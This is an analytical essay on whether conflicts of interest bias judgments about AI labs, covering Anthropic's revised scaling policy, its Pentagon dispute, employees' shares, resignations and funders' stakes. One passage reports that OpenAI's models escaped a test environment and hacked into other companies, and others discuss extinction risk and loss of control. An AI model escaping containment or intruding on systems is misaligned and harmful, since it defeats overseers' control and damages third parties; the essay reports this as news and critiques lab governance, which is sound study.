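| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
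| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing in the appendix | No commitment |

Anthropic doesn't list the last situation, but it probably describes the present better than the other three.

### A new reason or new facts?

Critics think Anthropic has given different reasons over time for the same conduct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that he could worry less because the company would not push the frontier. When that assurance lapsed, they pointed to the scaling policy instead, which the company has now weakened too. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them even if they were later tempted to abandon it. Such assurances helped Anthropic by making it easier for worried people to work there or leave it alone.

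The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic dropped the pledge when keeping it was about to become difficult. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leaders thought its models might well cross the next danger thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against hackers working for governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

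Karnofsky says that under the old rule he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, since admitting to them could have forced a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but the forensic experts who leaned towards whoever hired them didn't think their own judgments were unreasonable either. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the same perverse incentive. Removing the threat of a pause should make it easier for Anthropic to be honest about its models, but it also means that dangerous capabilities would no longer trigger one.

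One commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that people had written such long replies without mentioning the obvious financial conflicts of interest. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the co-founders whose shares are now worth billions.

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that the facts changed. In its announcement (2026), it explains that it had hoped dangerous capabilities would be easy to recognise and would prompt governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the old policy, says it always depended on such pledges turning into regulation, which he now considers extremely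 unlikely.

The change in politics is a better excuse than the existence of rivals, which was already well known in 2023. That year METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped develop the idea of scaling policies, discussed what should happen if careful companies slowed down and others rushed forward. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that such a situation "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky doesn't give politics as the main reason. He says the change is mainly about correcting design flaws, and that he never thought unilateral commitments were a good idea. Colleagues often support a decision for different reasons, but we would also expect different reasons if the decision came first and the justifications came later.

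Anthropic's argument predates 2026. METR had suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals wouldn't slow down, and Anthropic's earlier policy contained one. Mowshowitz points out that the old clause applied when another developer was crossing a danger threshold without safeguards, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross first. Anthropic still makes its founding argument that it must stay near the frontier to do safety research. The main change is that it has given up a condition under which the danger would have outweighed that reason, so this isn't a clear case of one reason replacing another.

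Some of the strongest support for Anthropic's decision to abandon its old policy comes from a critic, Habryka. He thinks the company should stop building bigger models and campaign for a pause, so he has no wish to make things easier for it. He still thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for the broken promise. Mowshowitz would also rather Anthropic admitted the change now than broke the pledge quietly later.

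Both readings predict that Anthropic would drop the pledge at about this time, so Eleanor learns more from what it did next. A company that thinks nobody can keep the risks low alone should be pressing hard for rules that bind everyone. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies", but a commenter complained that he had buried this deep in a long post. Dario Amodei's call in September for companies to slow down together is closer to what the honest reading predicts.

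The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, for some models, to have outsiders without major conflicts of interest review it. This requirement is a partial remedy for bias, if it lasts. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

But the argument Anthropic now relies on does badly on Buterin's test. The claim that a less careful rival would otherwise set the pace can justify almost any speed, as long as such a rival exists.

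### Refusing the Pentagon

Two days after dropping the pledge, Anthropic made a decision that is much harder to explain by money. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon*, officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's government work, label it a "supply chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

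Amodei refused on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and that Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. So he was rejecting two uses, not military work in general.

The Pentagon applied the label, as it had threatened. The label restricts the Pentagon's own use of Claude and its contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal grounds. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, 2026,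 *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

The contract at stake was small for a company worth about $1.4 trillion at its November share price. Amodei wrote on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that the label left the vast majority of customers unaffected. But his motives depend on what he expected to lose when he refused. The government was threatening to compel his company, and he couldn't be sure that customers would read the label as narrowly as he did.

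The refusal may also have benefited Anthropic, since a public stand on principle appeals to the staff and customers who chose the company for its principles. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* criticized the March statement as grovelling by a company back at the negotiating table. Still, Anthropic was fighting the label in court seven months later, which suggests the refusal was more than a gesture.

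Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for refusing the Pentagon, and has more hope for a lab that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take a stand later. But the refusal tested whether Anthropic would give up a customer, not whether it would give up building AI, which is what the founders wanted to do and what the convergence critique is about. The founders could refuse and still keep their work, their colleagues and their place at the frontier. They also kept some power, since a company that tells an army how it may use a model exercises considerable power.

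Suppose Eleanor has a 30% credence that Anthropic would stop building if the danger were great enough. She guesses that 80% of companies that would stop would have refused the Pentagon, compared with 40% of those that wouldn't stop. The refusal would raise her credence to 46%. She also guesses that half of the companies that would stop would have dropped the scaling pledge, compared with 80% of those that wouldn't stop. That would lower her credence to 35%. Her guesses could easily be wrong, but with numbers like these, the two decisions of that week nearly cancel out.

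Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back the first Claude is more relevant, although the company was much smaller then. Anthropic gave up a chance to release the first popular chatbot, and OpenAI did so instead. Eleanor would learn far more from a similar delay today than from any refused contract, and Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for a long time. Anthropic has promised to delay a dangerous model without waiting for its rivals, but only when it is clearly ahead, and it decides for itself whether it is.

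## Should we discount what lab employees conclude about their own employer?

Most people at frontier labs joined a company that already existed, usually knowing what its critics thought of it, and many believe that it makes the world safer. Anthropic alone had about 5,500 employees in July 2026, so if their opinions of the company are good evidence, there is a lot of it.

Few lab employees have explained themselves as fully as Joe Carlsmith, who moved to Anthropic in November 2025. At Open Philanthropy, he had led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. His new job was to help design Claude's character, including the document that describes how the model should behave.

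### What Carlsmith claimed

In a long essay about moving to Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that working there might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He thought his background suited the task, and he wanted to see from the inside what he had been writing about from a distance. He also gave an argument against the job, which is that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would do little about that.

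Carlsmith's claim is more modest than Oliver's about the opera. He said only that the job was promising enough to try, and that he wasn't sure he had made the right decision.

He was much surer of the danger. He put the chance that companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and said everyone who chose to work at Anthropic should face the fact that it might play an important part in this. He thought a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with today's knowledge. The only good justification he could see for trying was that someone else would otherwise build it.

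Readers have more reason to trust Carlsmith on AI risk than on Anthropic, because he published many of his views on AI risk before he joined a lab. In the essay announcing his job at Anthropic, he said the company probably does more good than harm. He may have held that opinion for years, but he had a stake in it by the time he explained it.

He also said that the judgement didn't settle his decision. He knew people doing safety research at companies he thought worse than Anthropic, and he felt strongly that they were right to be there. If that feeling was reliable, he argued, the fact that a company does harm isn't enough to show that nobody should work for it. But he knew these people, and most of us tend to think that people we know and respect are behaving well.

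Carlsmith's argument makes the number of thoughtful people at Anthropic less reassuring. If a researcher would take a job there whether or not the company did more good than harm, her taking it is no evidence that it does. Carlsmith saw this problem, and he wrote the essay partly because he worried that people would read his move as a fuller endorsement than he intended.

### The distortions he expected

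Carlsmith listed several ways the job might bias what he believed or said. He might come to rely on a high salary, own shares that would lose value if he pushed the company towards caution, or find himself in an echo chamber of colleagues. Anthropic would have to approve anything he published about his work there. He could write freely about other subjects but expected some informal pressure. He showed the essay itself to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

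As a precaution, he planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. He also planned to treat it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write in public as much as he wanted.

These precautions work best against distortions he can observe. He can count his essays, but would find it much harder to notice that a line of criticism no longer seemed interesting enough to write about.

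He was vaguer about what Anthropic would have to do to lose him. He thought there might come a time when it should drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would. Several readers asked what conditions he had in mind. One quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's scaling policy. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, which he called a difficult political judgement. The people at Anthropic who would make that judgement have more at stake in it than almost anyone else.

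### Should people who judge risk own shares?

A critic in the comments thought Carlsmith had skipped one of the most basic precautions. In the critic's view, someone whose work may lead him to conclude that a model is unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by saying so. The critic also wanted people with influence over risk assessments to sell their other AI investments, but admitted that this is hard when AI makes up so much of the stock market.

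Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, above all for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence. But he would not casually turn down that much money. He could give it away, and it would also buy him freedom and security and let him help his family. He gave weight to these personal benefits as well as to doing good. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better. He added that he would have the conflict even before the shares vested, because he would lose them if he left too early.

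This answer is reassuring by the standards of Lewis's argument, because Carlsmith didn't claim that keeping the shares was best for safety. But his candour doesn't make the shares less tempting, and someone who admits to a stake may be just as biased by it as someone who hides it.

The Anthropic employee who blamed most of his bias on his surroundings argued that the shares he already held hardly affected his decisions. He said he had never thought about them when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. He had found it easy to decide to make a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity, which the company would match. He added that if the shares influenced him much, he would put more effort into reducing his taxes.

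The remark about taxes is the most useful of these because it describes his behavior rather than what he notices about himself. It suggests he isn't preoccupied with money, but plenty of people who are careless about their taxes would hate to lose several million dollars.

He also argued that giving up his shares would achieve little. His colleagues hold far more shares and will probably donate to similar causes, so without his own he would still have 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This is a good argument against singling out his holding, but it doesn't show that he is impartial, since by his own account an employee who owned no shares would still want the company to prosper.

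Another reader suggested that if shares could sway a man's judgement, he was probably wrong for the job. The critic answered that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival is at stake, or that a particular decision would help. Even honourable people rationalise when things are that unclear, which is why societies generally don't want powerful people to have extreme conflicts of interest. The experiments on bargaining and on forensic experts support him, since people's judgements diverged most where the facts were most ambiguous.

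Even if the employee's surroundings bias him more than his shares do, as one participant pointed out, he still has reason to refuse the shares as well as make a plan for dealing with his friends, because the smaller bias still matters.

There was also a case for keeping the shares, since an employee who owns them and calls for caution is arguing against his own financial interest. A reader doubted this would impress outsiders, many of whom think warnings about AI are good for business. But it might impress colleagues, who know the speaker will lose money along with them.

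Carlsmith wasn't sure what pay rule a company should adopt. It could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash and keep their total pay the same. If it did neither, critics could still press safety researchers to refuse shares, but those researchers would then earn much less than the people who make the models more capable, and fewer good researchers would choose safety work.

Paying safety staff in cash of equal value avoids most of these problems. Suppose a risk evaluator has $3 million in shares and reports a flaw that delays a model and cuts the share price by 10%. She loses $300,000. If the company had paid her the $3 million in cash, she would lose nothing directly, though she would still depend on her employer for her salary and on her colleagues for goodwill. She can't easily arrange this herself, because an employee who refuses shares takes a pay cut.

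### "I'm doing more from within"

People who worry about AI and work at a lab often say they can do more good inside than outside. Vitalik Buterin thinks this argument fails his test, because an employee can use it whatever their company does. A chemist at a tobacco firm could say that she is making cigarettes less deadly, and the firm would go on selling them.

Some lab employees have influence they couldn't have elsewhere. Nobody outside Anthropic can write the document that Carlsmith went there to work on. But given Buterin's objection, an employee who claims such influence should be able to say what she expects to change, by what date, and what would persuade her that she had failed. For example, a tobacco chemist who says she will leave unless the firm stops advertising to teenagers within two years has made a claim that could turn out to be false.

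Carlsmith listed things that a lab is well placed to do, such as publishing demonstrations of alarming behaviour in its models and supporting good regulation, but said in a footnote that he was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing such things at great cost to its business. So employees who want to do good from within should expect to succeed mostly when safety costs the company little. The argument for working inside is much weaker if the employee hopes to influence the decision to stop.

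Carlsmith agreed that Anthropic might already be employing too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company, and he accepted that joining would add to the problem. Each new recruit may be right that he personally can do more good inside, but if hundreds of people act on that reasoning, the field could be worse off than if fewer had joined.

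### Recruitment, influence and inside knowledge

Suppose most of a lab's staff think the lab does good. They may have thought so before they applied, they may have come to think so while working there, or they may know something that outsiders don't.

Hiring and departures alone could produce a large majority of employees who think their lab does good. Suppose that 30% of qualified researchers think so, and that 40% of these believers would accept a job there, compared with 10% of the doubters. Believers would make up 63% of the new recruits. If 5% of the believers and 20% of the doubters then left each year, believers would make up 74% of those remaining after three years, even though nobody had changed their mind.

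Each of those believers might be reasoning well, so Eleanor would have no reason to dismiss any of their arguments. But she should ignore the 74%, because it reflects who joined and who stayed, and look at the 30% instead. If the staff had come to believe in the lab from seeing how it worked, the 74% would be the better guide.

Following the same people over several years would help to separate these explanations.

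| Why staff think well of the lab | Their views on the first day | Their views two years later | Their views after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab attracts and keeps believers | Already favourable | Little changed | Little changed |
| The job and colleagues change their minds | Like other researchers' | More favourable | Less favourable again |
| They learn things that outsiders don't know | Like other researchers' | More favourable | Still favourable |

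A lab could collect much of this with an anonymous survey on each employee's first day and once a year afterwards. Former employees' views would be harder to interpret. They have inside knowledge and no salary to protect, but some still own shares, and others left after a quarrel.

Comparing labs could also reveal bias. Staff at the leading companies know roughly the same things about AI. If the staff of three labs each thought their own was the most responsible, at least two groups would have to be wrong. Spamann found bias in his law students the same way, by comparing the predictions of those who had argued for opposite sides.

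The effect of money on employees' views would be easier to isolate than usual, because the value of these companies has risen so fast. Two people a lab hired for the same job a year apart may now differ greatly in wealth. If the richer person in such pairs were consistently more relaxed about releasing new models, that would suggest the shares influenced their views, though the extra year at the company could also explain it.

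The surveys published so far offer only crude evidence. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports the answers of 4,260 researchers surveyed in summer 2024. Researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. No researcher at a firm named AI's environmental damage as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of those at universities and research organisations.

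On other questions the employer made little difference. Companies save a great deal of money if they can train models on other people's work without permission, yet 43% of researchers in industry thought companies should need explicit permission, close to the 47% of academics who did. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% of researchers in both universities and companies worried most about human extinction.

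University and industry experts differ more in their attitudes to the companies themselves. In April 2025, Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* showed that university experts were much more likely than industry experts to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly.

So company employees trust companies more, but they don't take the industry's side on everything. All three explanations would predict this, and a one-time survey can't separate them. Most of these respondents didn't work at frontier labs, and neither survey compared staff and outsider opinions of the same lab. Until someone does that, outsiders have good reason to give little weight to employees' overall verdict on their own lab. They should give much more weight to employees' reports of events inside it, and more still to unflattering ones.

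### Warnings from people who stay

Employees at frontier labs have made some unflattering statements. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, staff from several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

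akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list of signatories from the first day, counts 1,134 names, of which 267 were anonymous. There were 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's.

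Signing the statement would have taken courage if the companies had objected, but an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei signed it, as did several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In June, Anthropic had already called for a way to pause AI development, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Sam Altman's remark that pacing AI is "in everyone's interest". Altman also said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

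The wording also made the statement easier to sign. Nate Soares, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, complained that it opens by saying AI could create a much better future but might not. He said that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, because it let people sign regardless of how dangerous they thought AI was. For the same reason, a signature is weak evidence of what the signer thinks.

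A few people went further in the comments they left beside their names. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Scholz's comment is more unusual, because most signatories criticised the race without criticising their own employer.

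An employee can sign and stay at her lab without giving up the convenient conclusion. Suppose one employee thinks that AI is very dangerous and that her lab is the safest one to develop it, while another agrees about the danger but thinks her lab is making things worse. Both could sign, so their signatures don't help Eleanor judge the lab. The signatories complain that competition stops any company from slowing down alone, which is also the usual reason for carrying on until everybody slows down.

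It is also easier to support a distant international agreement than a law that would bind one's own company next year. The Axios article *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, criticised technology companies that say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

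Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, took more of a risk in September 2026. Replying to a colleague who had resigned, he wrote that people at the company really did believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and few investors would welcome these statements.

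The number was unremarkable among his peers. Carlsmith had published a double-digit estimate the year before, and attendees at a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026 gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent loss of control before 2100. Outsiders hear such figures differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

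Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". His estimate and his admission about the missing plan went against his interests, so they deserve a lot of weight. His praise of his employer deserves less, because we would expect it from an employee.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own the most shares, so if Marks is right, owning shares doesn't seem to make people play down the danger. But employees can believe in the danger and still want Anthropic to continue, since the greater the danger, the more it seems to matter that careful people are in the lead. It would be inconvenient for them to conclude that Anthropic should stop.

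### What it costs to leave

Jacob Coxon, the colleague Hubinger and Marks were replying to, did give up shares by resigning. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he announced his resignation in a post that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and so received none. Other researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked at their companies for years and presumably kept their shares.

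Nobody has said how much the shares were worth, and an experienced AI researcher can find another well-paid job. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised its staff more harshly than Anthropic's, saying they had not absorbed what was at stake, so those shares don't explain what he said. His post drew more than 115 million views, and attention is a reward too, but he could hardly have counted on it. Gizmodo notes that he acknowledged he was not revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

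His sacrifice makes it likely that he meant what he said. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was afraid that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Outsiders can judge that argument themselves, and his being an insider doesn't make it stronger.

He was in a much better position than outsiders to describe how staff talk. In his account, Anthropic's employees understand the risks but are caught in a race, because they believe no rival would behave as responsibly as they would. He thought this sometimes went too far, and described an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped people justify pushing ahead. He had heard this belief that "it has to be us" at a company where he had worked for only a few months.

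A single resignation is weak evidence about the company. If each of Anthropic's 5,500 employees had a one in 5,000 chance of leaving like this in a given year, about one would do so each year even if the company behaved well. It would be more informative to know whether safety researchers leave one lab more often than another, and whether those who leave agree about what went wrong.

Coxon and Hubinger both worked at Anthropic and signed the July statement, and Hubinger said that Coxon was right about the danger, yet Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Coxon had been there for only four months and had no vested shares, so he probably had less to lose by leaving, which fits the idea that stakes influence people's decisions. But Coxon also worked on training models, while Hubinger tries to make them safe, so even if both thought that Anthropic did more harm than good, Hubinger would have had a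 better reason to stay.

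## Does the heuristic apply to funders of AI safety work?

Researchers who study AI's dangers outside the labs don't answer to a lab's managers, but they do depend on funders. The biggest funder of non-profits that work on AI safety is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who was also one of Anthropic's first investors. A funder in his position can have several reasons to think well of a lab. He may own part of it, be close to its founders, or value having a say in what it does. If he has already given it money, he won't want to believe that the money did harm.

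Funders probably hear less criticism than most people, because many of those best able to judge their decisions hope to get grants from them.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy published its reasons for recommending a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI was still a non-profit, so the grant bought no shares, but it gave Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board. He would oversee safety and governance with one other board member. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the research the grant funded.

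Open Philanthropy reasoned that a few industry organisations were trying to build AI that would transform the world and had the talent to do it. Safety researchers would need a good environment inside such organisations, whose support would also make the subject more respectable. If transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing the risks. Since nobody could plan that far ahead, being close to OpenAI seemed more useful than funding any one line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more work on alignment and on future policy problems.

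Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but that doesn't show the grant was wise, since an organisation can be important because of the harm it does.

Near the end of the announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted its description. So OpenAI staff may have helped decide that OpenAI deserved the money.

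The plan that looked best for safety also gave Karnofsky a role at an exciting organisation where two of his housemates worked. An innocent explanation is that few people in 2017 understood both AI and its dangers, and many of them knew each other, so any funder who took their advice would have ended up close to OpenAI. Because he knew the staff socially, Karnofsky may also have learned things about OpenAI that a stranger would have missed.

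Open Philanthropy expected some of the benefits to go to itself. It hoped to form relationships with leading researchers and to be better placed to "generally promote the ideas and goals that we prioritize within AI". Buterin distrusts this kind of argument because a funder with quite different goals could have used it just as well.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the sum meant little to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI. If he was right, the grant's main effect may have been to signal to researchers worried about AI that OpenAI was a good place to work.

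Fortune (2025) reports that Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. During those years OpenAI set up its for-profit company and built GPT-3. Karnofsky has since acknowledged in an interview that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. Moskovitz fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business. But OpenAI might have been more reckless without Karnofsky. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a later online discussion, one participant said it is hard to tell what difference any board member makes. Another disputed that the seat had cost much, recalling that Sam Altman had offered it in the spirit of "hey would you like to join in on this?"

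In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". That was the right question, and it was sensible to commit to it in advance. But if outsiders can't observe the answer, the best evidence comes from the person who held the board seat, who would naturally like to think he had achieved something.

Open Philanthropy also tried to check its own beliefs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that his team there was investigating hypotheses summarized early on as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team could find that AI is dangerous without learning whether funding a lab was a good response. Karnofsky has since moved to Anthropic too.

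### Displacing money that doesn't care

Anthropic was a company from the start, so its early supporters could also profit. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, led its first funding round of $124 million in 2021. He had become worried about AI after a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009, and had since invested in DeepMind and sat on its board. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, on the principle that "I want to displace money that doesn't care".

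Whether this works depends on what would have happened without Tallinn. If other investors were ready to provide the same sum, his money changed who owned Anthropic but not how fast it could grow. If they weren't, he helped create another competitor. Tallinn saw this second possibility and told Semafor he had been ambivalent because founding Anthropic was also "proliferation".

In the first case, Tallinn's investment helped only if he used his shares to influence the company. He did not take a board seat, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries. Moskovitz, who also invested in the first round, attended board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

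By 2023 Tallinn thought the plan had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published its open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained of a "dissonance" between worrying about AI in private and taking no public step to deal with it. He still considered Anthropic by far the most careful lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work. He wanted governments to limit the computing power companies could use to train new models.

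Investing to displace careless money is a convenient principle, since anyone who wants shares in a promising company can claim to care more than the next buyer. But Tallinn said the principle had failed, and a limit on computing power would probably have hurt the companies he had invested in. Eleanor can therefore give his criticism of the labs a lot of weight.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's leading donors, also seemed to be an investor who was worried about AI. He led Anthropic's second funding round, which raised $580 million, and FTX invested $500 million, according to Fortune. FTX then collapsed, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. In 2024 the people winding up the exchange sold Anthropic shares for $884 million to repay its customers. Bankman-Fried's concern about AI may have been real, but a founder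 who accepts money because the investor shares her worries can't easily check where the money came from or who will end up owning the shares.

### What Moskovitz did with his shares

Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. The transfer went further than the pledges of the co-founders, who can still revoke them. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Moskovitz told the New York Times that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down, according to an extract in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

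His statement is evidence against interest, because a slowdown would probably reduce the value of the shares he gave away and so the good they could do. But his spokesman declined to name the non-profit that holds them, so outsiders can't tell which safety organisations depend on Anthropic's share price, and grantees may not know either.

Bass (2026), a critic, offered a guess in a post on X, claiming that the shares belong to the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and that their value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll", arguing that the evaluator, METR, could not judge Anthropic fairly because its funders depend on those shares.

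That goes much too far. Neither Moskovitz nor his spokesman has confirmed who holds the shares. The couple's fortune came from Facebook, and they were funding AI safety work years before Anthropic existed, so the work wouldn't necessarily end if Anthropic failed. METR does not seem to have become deferential, either. Mowshowitz's October 2026 newsletter on Anthropic covers METR's questions about the methods behind a risk report. Still, a milder version of the charge is reasonable. An evaluator whose main funder would lose billions if a lab's shares fell would have a reason to hesitate before publishing something that might cause the fall.

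### When a lab's shares pay for charity

This kind of dependence may soon become much more common, because Anthropic encourages its staff to donate their shares to charity and matches the donations with shares of its own. It reportedly offered early employees three shares for each one they donated, on up to half of their equity, and offers later recruits one for one, on up to a quarter. If an early employee pledges shares worth $1 million, charity gets shares worth $4 million.

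Canelakes writes that about half of the staff take part, and cites a TechCrunch estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that Anthropic will add about $53 billion. Those figures imply that around two thirds of the pledged shares earned the higher match. They are based on a price of $95 a share, and a 10% fall from that price would cost charities $7.6 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

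Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company, could depend on the share price even more strongly, because the board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set level. If the shares rose by half and the board added the 2%, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so the fund's value would roughly double.

Little of this money has moved yet, since many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes charities that work on extreme poverty and wild animals preparing for the money. But even a twentieth of the $76 billion that employees and the match may provide would give safety groups $3.8 billion.

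OpenAI has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* reports that much of the foundation's wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI's business rather than cash it can give away. The foundation is supposed to hold the company to its mission, but Inside Philanthropy (2026) adds that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Those directors would have to weigh a warning about OpenAI's models against both the company's profits and the foundation's grants.

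### Do grantees soften their criticism?

Grantees may avoid offending a funder without being asked to. A researcher choosing between two projects may prefer the one that won't embarrass a donor, or a director may cut the harshest sentence from a report. Groups hoping for money have the same reason to be careful as those that already have it.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder, and he expects medium-sized donors to become important. But having thousands of donors may be little safer than having one if they all work for Anthropic, just as a hundred endorsements from people with the same stake may be worth little more than one. Those donors have the same employer and own the same shares, so a safety group that called for Anthropic to close might offend nearly all of them at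 once.

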